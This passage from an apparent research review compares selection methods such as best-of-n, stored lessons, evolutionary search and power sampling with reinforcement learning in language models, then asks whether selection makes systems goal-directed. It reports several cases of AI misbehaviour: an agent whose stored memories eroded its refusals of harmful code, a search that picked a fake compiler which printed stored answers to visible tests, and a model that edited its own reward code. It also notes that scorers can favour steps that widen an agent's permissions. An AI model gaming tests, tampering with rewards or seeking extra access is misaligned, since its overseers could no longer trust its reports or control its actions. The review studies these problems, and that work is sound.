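Other comparisons favour training. On a hard version of one of the same tasks, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) ran GEPA once and then trained with reinforcement learning. This did no better than reinforcement learning alone, even with a much larger budget for GEPA. Alternating between the two during training did better, reaching 21.2% accuracy. Pairing those trained weights with a prompt that GEPA had optimized for the original model lowered accuracy to 17.9%. A saved prompt may therefore lose some of its value when the operator changes the model.

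*GFlowPO* (2026) uses outcomes to update the weights of the model that writes the prompts, so it involves training even though an operator might describe it as a search for prompts. On one task its accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 77.0% for GEPA.

### A library of lessons compared with reinforcement learning

In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) imitated GRPO without changing the model's weights. The model made five attempts at each of 100 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. When some attempts succeeded and others failed, the same model compared them and wrote a short lesson about the difference. It added the lesson to a library or used it to revise or delete an older lesson. After three passes through the problems, the library became part of the prompt for new problems.

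They tested the method, with a tool for running code, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high school students. The table also gives the results they quote for four models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Method | Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Cost of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved lessons | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 80.0% → 82.7% | 67.9% → 73.3% | $18 |
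| Saved lessons | Qwen3-32B | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% | $4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6% → 56.7–67.0% | 23.1% → 33.3–59.8% | $10,000–20,000 |

The Youtu-Agent Team emphasise that DeepSeek with $18 of lessons beats all the 32-billion-parameter models that cost thousands of dollars to train, but DeepSeek is about twenty times larger and already beat them without the lessons. The two 32-billion-parameter models are fairer to compare because they started with similar scores. On the 2024 problems, reinforcement learning added 27 to 37 points and the lessons added about four. Saved lessons are a cheap way to slightly improve a model that the operator can't train, but here they were not close to a substitute for training.

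The controls show that the lessons depended on outcomes. When DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without attempting the problems, its 2025 score was 67.3%, slightly below where it started. When it compared attempts without knowing which were right, it reached 68.9%, so most of the gain needed the answer key. This differs from what Kwon and colleagues found. Models may make little use of a bare score in the context but benefit when they compare successes with failures and write down the difference. The evidence is thin because each AIME has only 30 problems, and a gain of 5.4 points is less than two problems.

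The lessons affect behaviour only while they are in the prompt, so deleting the library restores the model's original behaviour. But an operator may have little reason to delete a library that raises scores, so the change can last as long as a change to the weights would.

### When memories of success make an agent less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined how such memories affect behaviour that the scores don't measure. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

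Fixing bugs doesn't require harmful code, so this was a side effect. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of choosing successful strategies from the effect of adding any coding instructions. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references, it refused 66.9% of the requests, which recovered about a quarter of the loss.

They also simulated a customer service agent that stored past conversations with the customers' ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about fifty conversations. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its rate of unsafe answers had jumped by the sixtieth conversation. The exact timing is uncertain because the researchers tested it on only ten questions at a time. But an agent that looks up similar past cases could plausibly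 change this suddenly, since one highly rated case can influence every later conversation that resembles it.

In a larger test with 40 histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often copied a response that had earned good ratings but was wrong for the new case. They never gave an unsafe answer without the histories. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so these rates don't show how often real memories would mislead an agent. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a later benchmark for this problem, covers 36 types of risk. In one example, a medical assistant stores the advice that caffeine relieves headaches because one user confirmed that it worked.

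### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search carries programs, rather than lessons, from one attempt to the next. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, it keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The best programs become the starting points for the next round. Small improvements can therefore accumulate into a program that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

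The method doesn't depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But designing the evaluator takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

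If the evaluator has a gap, the search can keep a candidate that exploits it and discard honest work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that check one feature at a time, then graded the programs with hidden tests that combine those features. For one task, writing a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran inside a tree search that favours high-scoring candidates. The search produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later found a program that recognised the visible test files and printed stored answers. The search chose this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

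The researchers did no training, so selection alone explains the choice. Codex's earlier training may help explain why it wrote the fake compiler, but a search that ranks candidates by visible tests will rank such a program highly whatever its origin. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed together. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since some of these programs were probably just unfinished.

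Longer searches tended to widen the gap. In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible score measured a piece of code by itself, and the hidden score measured whether that code sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

Attempts to fix this had mixed results:

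- **Self-review:** The researchers had the model check for cheating whenever its visible score improved. This cut the share of graphics tasks with only a visible improvement from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.
- **More visible tests:** Adding tests that combine features reduced the gap on an SQL database task from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, broader tests increased it by 25 points.

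An evolutionary search doesn't change the model, but the winning program remains after the search ends. If people use that program, any exploit in it stays in use.

### Training on the winners

In expert iteration, a developer samples attempts from a model, keeps the successful ones, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats this with the new model. STaR, a method from 2022, does this with written reasoning that led to a correct answer. Distilling best-of-n works the same way, except that the developer keeps the highest-scoring output for each task. The new behaviour appears in the model's first attempt and remains when the scorer is removed.

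This is a form of reinforcement learning, even though the fine-tuning step only teaches the model to predict text. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the update to the weights is

average of r(y) × ∇ log P(y) over all attempts,

where r(y) is the reward for attempt y and ∇ log P(y) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failures drop out. The update then equals

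pass rate × average of ∇ log P(y) over the successful attempts.

Fine-tuning on the successful attempts uses that second average, so both methods push the model's weights in the same direction and differ only in step size. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* and extend the result to mixtures that include successes from earlier versions of the model, provided the older successes are suitably weighted.

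They also tested the loop with Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, on three kinds of planning puzzle. In each generation, the model tried 1,000 puzzles of one kind, a program discarded the invalid plans, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the shortest valid plan for each puzzle solved so far. After five generations, the number of puzzles solved rose by 196% for both stacking blocks and pushing boxes, and by 401% for directing planetary rovers. The researchers measured progress on the same puzzles that supplied the training data, so some of the gain may come from remembering earlier solutions. But later generations also found much longer plans than the original model did, which suggests that the model had learned more than a better answer format.

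Bad strategies can enter the weights in the same way. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its winning attempts at a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it on a new task where it could edit the code that computed its reward. After training on winning attempts from runs with feedback, the model edited that code in a single attempt without feedback, though very rarely and in only two of three repetitions of the experiment. It never did so after training on winners from single attempts. The amount of training may explain part of this difference, since two of the three repetitions without feedback stopped early for lack of progress. High scores on the training tasks also required cheating, so almost every training example contained it, which would be unusual in real data.

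A developer who has kept the old weights can return to them, but correcting the new ones is harder. Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had become less safe after training on tasks it had generated. The share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Changing the weights during a single task

In test-time training, a system updates the model while searching for a solution to one problem. *MIGRATE* (Phan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with GRPO. In each round, the system combines new attempts, some of the best earlier ones, and new variations on those. It scores them all, updates the weights to favour the better ones, and samples again from the changed model. It stops when it finds the best possible solution or runs out of attempts.

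One test was a game in which the model guesses a hidden word and is told how close in meaning each guess is. With 1,000 guesses, the method, which updates the model's weights, improved by 25% on the next best method, which kept the weights fixed and asked the model for variations on its best guesses so far. Both methods reused their best guesses, so the result suggests that updating the weights adds a benefit beyond showing the model what worked.

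The system trains only a small set of added weights and starts each problem from the original model. Nothing carries over to the next problem if the operator discards the added weights afterwards, but saving them produces an ordinary model trained on outcomes. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) draws the same distinction between AlphaEvolve, which leaves the model unchanged, and TTT-Discover, which adapts the weights to one problem. Users might not notice the difference, since both systems search for a long time and return an answer.

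### How stored winners turn selection into training

Selection becomes training when outcomes change the model's weights. By that definition, retries, feedback, saved lessons and evolved programs are still selection, while distillation and test-time training are training. Although the definition is clear, a developer can move from selection to training without anyone deciding to.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent with best-of-n, saves the transcripts of attempts that pass the tests, and deletes the rest to save space. Another team later fine-tunes the next model on company data that includes these transcripts. The team trains the model only to predict the next token, but deleting the failures already acted as a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The update from these transcripts therefore has the same direction as reinforcement learning on whether the tests passed.

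The effects of small biases in the filter then grow with each round. If 10% of the agent's attempts delete an inconvenient test, and these attempts pass twice as often as the others, they make up 18% of the saved transcripts. If the next model copies the saved transcripts perfectly and the company repeats the process, the share rises to 31% in the second round and 47% in the third. The odds double each round because the filter keeps these attempts at twice the rate of the others.

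People outside the company can also filter a model's outputs. They are more likely to publish a model's code if it works, and developers later collect that code from the web for training data. Corrêa and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's training data included text that users had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share. They warn that nobody designs the reward implied by these choices, and that it could conflict with a model's safety training.

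This also complicates the idea of a base model. If earlier models wrote much of a base model's training text, and people kept that text because it worked, the new model has learned from outcomes even though its developer never rewarded it for any. To tell whether a model is free of outcome-based training, one therefore needs to know both the training algorithm and how people filtered the training text.

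## How much of the effect of reinforcement learning selection can reproduce

An ideal experiment would take a model that has never been trained on outcome rewards, apply selection to one copy and reinforcement learning to another, and compare the two. Researchers have run part of this experiment in board games and most of it in mathematics, but they have barely started on the long tasks that agents now carry out.

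### Search on top of models that imitate people

The clearest case is chess and Go, where people have recorded millions of games and a program can try out moves without consequences. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added tree search to networks trained to imitate human players. For chess, they used Maia, a set of networks that other researchers had trained on games from the website Lichess. Each learned from about ten million games at one skill level, and the strongest, Maia1900, imitates players rated from 1900 to 1999. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games.

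Without search, each network picks a move at random according to its prediction of what a human would play. With search, it first runs 50 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search. The network's move predictions act as the proposer, and its second output, which estimates who will win, acts as the value function. Versions with different values of c, the constant that holds the search close to the proposer, each played 1,000 games against the network alone. Some won more than 90% of their games, which corresponds to a gap of about 380 points on the usual chess rating scale.

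Search also made the networks better at predicting human moves, as long as the search stayed close to the proposer. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted correctly, with a standard error of about 0.1 or less.

| Network | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maia1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
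| Go | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Although search optimizes for wins, it could improve the networks' predictions of human moves, probably because good players look ahead themselves and a network that answers in a single pass copies their first impressions better than their calculations. This explanation fits the results across skill levels, where search helped more with stronger players, and most when a network had to predict players better than those it had learned from. With c at 0.5, however, all three networks predicted human moves less well than they did without search.

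The win rate probably overstates what search adds to the network's best play. Both sides sampled their moves, so the network without search sometimes played low-probability moves, many of which search filters out. Jacob and colleagues also didn't test their programs against people. Maia1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates, and search seems to close much of that gap. AlphaZero, however, reached a superhuman level through reinforcement learning.

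The imitators were not rewarded for winning, but the system still had information about outcomes, because its value estimate was learned from the results of the human games. The system also had an exact simulator, because the rules of chess determine the position that follows each move.

### Solutions that base models already produce

Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, so researchers can compare language models before and after outcome-based training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training gives a model new abilities or mostly makes solutions it could already produce more frequent. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem from each model and compared the models' coverage at different numbers of attempts, k. Their mathematics tests used base models from the Qwen2.5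 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions had learned with GRPO, which rewarded them only for correct final answers.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct solutions easier to sample but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.

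Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Most of the coverage therefore seems genuine, although the AIME sample is tiny. They found a similar pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests. However, those comparisons started from models that already had instruction training, so they are weaker evidence about base models.

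Coverage is only an upper limit on what an operator gets, because a scorer still has to find the correct attempt. Yue and colleagues say they used coverage to study what a model can do, not how useful it is in practice.

### Training that extends what a model can solve

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) later disputed the idea that training only redistributes what the base model already does. They start from a weakness of GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails, none scores above the average, so none becomes more likely. With eight attempts per group and a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, this happens more than 99% of the time. In ordinary training, the model therefore learns almost nothing from the problems that would extend what it can solve.

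Their method runs for three rounds, each with three stages:

1. They sample up to 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model can currently solve.
2. They train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit. Half are problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and half are problems that it doesn't solve within 256.
3. They run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, which can now include some that the model used to fail every time.

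They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used. The curriculum raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the originals failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. But the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the originals could solve.

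The new approaches may have come from the teacher rather than from reinforcement learning, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions can extend coverage. The starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.3% for the base version of that model on four years of AIME problems. Some of the curriculum's gain may therefore come from fixing a problem with the test set-up, such as unfinished answers. Cai and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project that reports wider coverage from longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning.

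### Sharpening a model with its own probabilities

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's likely solutions more likely, an operator might get the same effect by sampling differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. They found α = 4 worked best.

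Suppose a model writes one of four solutions. The first has a probability of 40% and begins with step A. The other three have 20% each and begin with step B. Power sampling with α = 4 chooses the first solution with probability 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴), or 84%. Low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model's output less random, applies the same exponent to one step at a time. Step A starts with a probability of 40% and step B with 60%, so low-temperature sampling chooses step A only 16% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favour a less likely first step when it leads to a solution that is more likely than any other.

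Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible outputs, so Karan and Du approximate the target with an older statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The system writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. It picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it.
3. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the system was to propose each. The rescaling constant cancels out of this comparison.
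4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times before it writes the next block.

Power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as one ordinary attempt and uses no tests, answer key or reward model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) relates it to the tilted distribution, which multiplies P(y) by exp(r(y)/β). If the reward r(y) is β(α − 1) log P(y), the multiplier is P(y)^(α−1) and the product is P(y)^α. Power sampling therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that rewards the model's own confidence instead of good results.

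Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it beat GRPO with all three models tested. From these results, Karan and Du claim that sampling from a base model can match reinforcement learning.

That claim needs some qualification. Low-temperature sampling alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.0%, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from GRPO. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so their HumanEval scores measure how well that training transfers to programming, not what training on programming could achieve. The gain from power sampling also depends heavily on the starting score. Karan and Du report that it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.9% to 62.2% on HumanEval, a gain of 29 points. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports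 a rise from 64.0% to 76.2% with the same method, model and benchmark, a gain of 12 points.

Azizi and colleagues also built a faster version, which runs attempts in parallel and resamples them, as particle methods do. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 71.5%, compared with 70.6% for the original method. It took 1.6 times as long as an ordinary attempt, whereas the original method took 28 times as long as an ordinary attempt.

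Talwar and colleagues doubt that any of these programs sample from the power distribution. In one run of the particle method with 64 parallel attempts, the final set descended from only six different beginnings. They found that a simple form of best-of-n, which regularly keeps the partial outputs with the highest probability under the base model, largely reproduced the gains. They also trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely, but the improvements were noisy and appeared only with certain models and tasks. Power sampling therefore seems to work as ordinary selection in which the proposer also scores the outputs.

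### A comparison on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim with stronger reinforcement learning and harder problems. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, using about 17,000 competition problems after removing those that also appear in AIME 2022 or 2023. They also ran power sampling on each base model without GRPO, using Karan and Du's settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The table compares their results with two from Karan and Du's earlier study. The middle column shows low-temperature sampling for Karan and Du, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, for Zhang and colleagues.

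| Study | Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature or greedy | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
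| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

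On MATH-500, power sampling added between 2.35 and 3.50 points, 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain. It clearly improved only the smaller Qwen model's score on the 2025 exam, and that score was no better than with greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning scored about 10 to 11 points higher than power sampling on MATH-500 and about 6 to 14 points higher on AIME.

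Power sampling also didn't widen the range of problems solved. With eight attempts per problem on MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 problems with it and 408 without it. Sharpening can hurt systems that combine many samples. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that repeated outputs may consistently agree on a wrong answer, which a majority vote would then select.

### Replacing a few of the base model's choices

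To find the source of the remaining gain, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its trained version. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models had different most likely tokens, in which case they used the trained model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The replacements recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

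The replacements also affected the text that came after them, because the base model continues from whatever text it has. Its answers averaged 3,248 tokens without the replacements and 6,217 with them. Replacing 4% of the tokens in the longer answers means around 250 replacements per answer, so the "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle are few only relative to the length of the text. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, often as paraphrases, so the number that mattered may be much smaller.

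The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, achieving about a third of the gain from training. Replacing later tokens with the trained model's added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places gave only 14.7%, so most of the later gain came from the trained model's tokens rather than from reduced randomness.

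Simple rules didn't work as a substitute. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before it checks a step, compared with about 0.3 times for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places typical of the trained model, accuracy fell to 4.5%, which suggests that the word helps only where something needs checking.

These results show how step-level selection could reproduce most of the benefit of training. The base model writes nearly all of the text, and the trained model works like a scorer that corrects single tokens. But that scorer must first be trained on outcomes, and both models must run at every token, so Zhang and colleagues used the method as a diagnostic tool.

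A base model's uncertainty helps locate the important positions in a response. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, restrict power sampling to positions where the model is unsure of the next token. Their method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and had the best or joint best accuracy in five of nine tests. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the base model's confidence indicates where training changes its predictions most. Choosing the right token at those positions is harder and has so far required information about outcomes.

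### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du's baseline was sampling at a temperature of 1, at which the model often picks unlikely tokens. Zhang and colleagues' baseline used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, so it already included much of the easy improvement. Karan and Du's method adds 21 to 25 points on MATH-500 with the two Qwen models over their own baseline, but 6 to 8 points over low-temperature sampling.

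The trained models in the two studies also differ, and the one Zhang and colleagues used is harder to match because it learned to reason at length. It averaged about 6,500 tokens on AIME, twice as many as its base model, and used some of them to check its work. In Karan and Du's experiment, GRPO barely lengthened the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from an average of 600 tokens to 671, with a limit of 3,072.

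Sharpening also helps only when the likely answers tend to be right. In the earlier example, it raised the probability of a correct solution from 40% to 84%. If the correct solution instead has a probability of 10% and three wrong ones have 30% each, the same formula lowers the correct one to 0.4%. A base model that solves a tenth of AIME problems on a single attempt will often be in the second situation.

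Power sampling can also make long answers repetitive. On AIME, it raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because repeated text is easy to predict and so has a high probability. This resembles over-optimization of a learned scorer, with the model's own probability as the score. Selecting harder for high probability then produces useless text.

Even so, sharpening can still improve a model after reinforcement learning. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a way to train a model towards its own power distribution, so that it needs only one attempt per question. This added 4.4 points on MATH-500 to a model already trained with verified rewards. Like distillation, the method moves the effect of selection into the weights.

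### How many attempts make up for the training

Power sampling is a hard test for selection because its scorer has no information about outcomes. The coverage figures from Zhang and colleagues show how well selection could do with a perfect scorer. With four attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base produced at least one correct answer for 20.8% of the AIME problems, slightly more than the 19.8% that its trained version solved with one attempt. The larger Qwen model reached 27.3% with four attempts, compared with 28.3% for one attempt by its trained version. On these problems, selecting among four or five attempts with a perfect scorer would therefore match the effect of training.

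Training has a much larger advantage over selection when the scorer is weaker. Averaged over the four competition years, the smaller base model scored 16.7% with majority voting among 16 attempts, still below the trained model's score with one attempt. On MATH-500, even a perfect scorer with 16 attempts would get only 82.9% from that base model, while the trained model solved 84.4% with one. This is surprising because the MATH-500 problems are easier than the competition problems. Perhaps the base model fails on some of them for the same reason every time, such as a badly formatted answer, in which case more samples would help little.

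Selection also works on the trained model. With four attempts and a perfect scorer, the trained model would solve 29.6% of the AIME problems, nine percentage points more than its base model. This lead disappears only at 256 attempts, where the base model solves 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. An operator with a good scorer and a normal number of attempts therefore benefits from both training and selection.

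### From games and mathematics to long tasks

The mathematics results assume that attempts are independent and harmless, and that someone can recognise a correct answer at the end. Training is harder to replace on long tasks because selecting among finished attempts works poorly, as the earlier 100-step example showed. Suppose a base model gets each stage of a task right 80% of the time, its trained version does so 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. With 20 stages, the base model needs about 38 attempts and a perfect scorer to succeed as often as the trained model does in one attempt. With 50 stages, it needs about 5,600.

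Step-level selection could close that gap with only twice the sampling. With two candidates at each stage and a perfect scorer, the base model gets each stage right 96% of the time, which is better than the trained model. In practice, though, the scorers that reliably judged unfinished attempts in Agentic Monte Carlo had themselves been trained on outcomes. Chess is unusually well suited to step-level selection because its value estimates come from training on millions of finished games and a program can undo any move it tries.

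The closest experiment with agents is by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They gave a model a tool for searching a small collection of paragraphs and trained a copy with GRPO on 200 questions. Some test questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. More attempts with only one search each cannot replace the second search, so the researchers varied both the number of attempts, up to 64, and the number of searches allowed, up to five.

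With the full budget, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the original never did and missed one that the original solved. The two models were about equal with few attempts, and the gap widened with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do on tasks that require several linked steps.

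The numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. If training made no difference, a split of five to one or more extreme would occur about 22% of the time. On a control set of 100 mathematics problems without the search tool, the trained model gained three and lost three. A comparison with ordinary imitation gives somewhat stronger evidence. A copy trained on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions solved 73 of the sequential ones. The GRPO model solved nine that this copy never solved, and the copy solved one that the GRPO model never solved.

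The model Zhai and colleagues call the base is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction training. Their task, with at most five searches, is also short by the standards of current agents. The web and software agents in the tree search experiments also used chat models. No published study appears to compare a true base model's performance with and without selection on long tasks with real tools.

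One practical obstacle is that base models often don't follow a required format. Yue and colleagues saw many badly formatted or nonsensical answers from theirs, and an agent whose commands the scaffold can't read will fail without producing any usable attempts to select from. A developer could avoid this by training a base model on human demonstrations of tool use that haven't been filtered by success. The experiment would then compare four versions of that model on tasks with hundreds of steps: alone, with selection, with outcome-based training, and with both. It would also need to use several scorers, including one that has never learned from outcomes, to show how much of any gain comes from selection and how much from what the scorer has learned.

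## Whether selection makes a system goal-directed

Selection can give a system a goal that its model doesn't have. If a program samples ten patches for a bug from a model and returns the one that passes the most tests, the goal of passing tests lies in the scorer and the selection rule. The scores don't affect how likely the model is to write any given patch.

An operator can check whether a system's goal comes from its scorer by changing the scorer. If the program ranks patches by length, shortest first, instead of by test results, it returns short patches from the next task on, while the proposer's output stays the same. If a developer has trained a model to pass tests, changing the training score afterwards does nothing, because the tendency to pass tests is in the weights.

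### Obstacles, persistence and useful means

A goal-directed system should adapt when something blocks its usual method, keep trying after a failure, and take intermediate steps that help it succeed. A selection loop can do all of this even if the proposer does none of it reliably.

Suppose the most common fix for the crash on empty files needs a library that isn't installed. Nine of ten attempts use the library and fail, and the tenth happens to fix the crash without it. The selector returns the tenth, so the system gets around the missing library without any part of it recognising the problem. But the system can adapt only as far as the candidates vary, so it fails if all ten attempts use the library.

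Persistence can also come from outside the model. A base model may write that a bug can't be fixed and stop, but a script can rerun the model until the tests pass. In the SWE-Search run described earlier, the agent declared its task finished, but a low score from the value function led to further work.

Some steps, such as getting wider permissions or more computing time, help with many different goals. A base model generates such steps about as often as its training text would lead us to expect. A scorer that accurately predicts success will give higher scores to these steps whenever they help, even though nobody designed it to reward wider permissions.

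However, a prompt can give the proposer a goal without any selection. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) count a model that has only learned to predict human text as not goal-directed, but add that a scaffold can use it in a goal-directed way by stating a goal in the prompt before each action. The model then writes what a person with that goal would probably have written. The result is likely to be a typical attempt, while selection picks out the unusually successful attempts.

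### Measuring goal-directedness in the model and in the system

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which can apply to either level. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to something is justified when it helps us predict its behaviour. MEG compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing.

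For a single decision, the goal-based prediction gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility and β is the assumed level of competence. If there are k possible actions and π(d) is the predicted probability of action d, then

MEG = the average of log π(d) − log(1/k) over the actions actually taken,

using whichever β predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

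Now suppose the mouse chooses at random, and a selector draws several of its choices and keeps one that leads to the cheese, if any does. The mouse alone has a MEG of zero. With two draws, the system reaches the cheese 75% of the time and scores 0.13. With four draws it scores 0.46, and with ten it is within 0.01 of the maximum. By this measure, selection can make a system almost fully goal-directed even when the proposer is not goal-directed at all.

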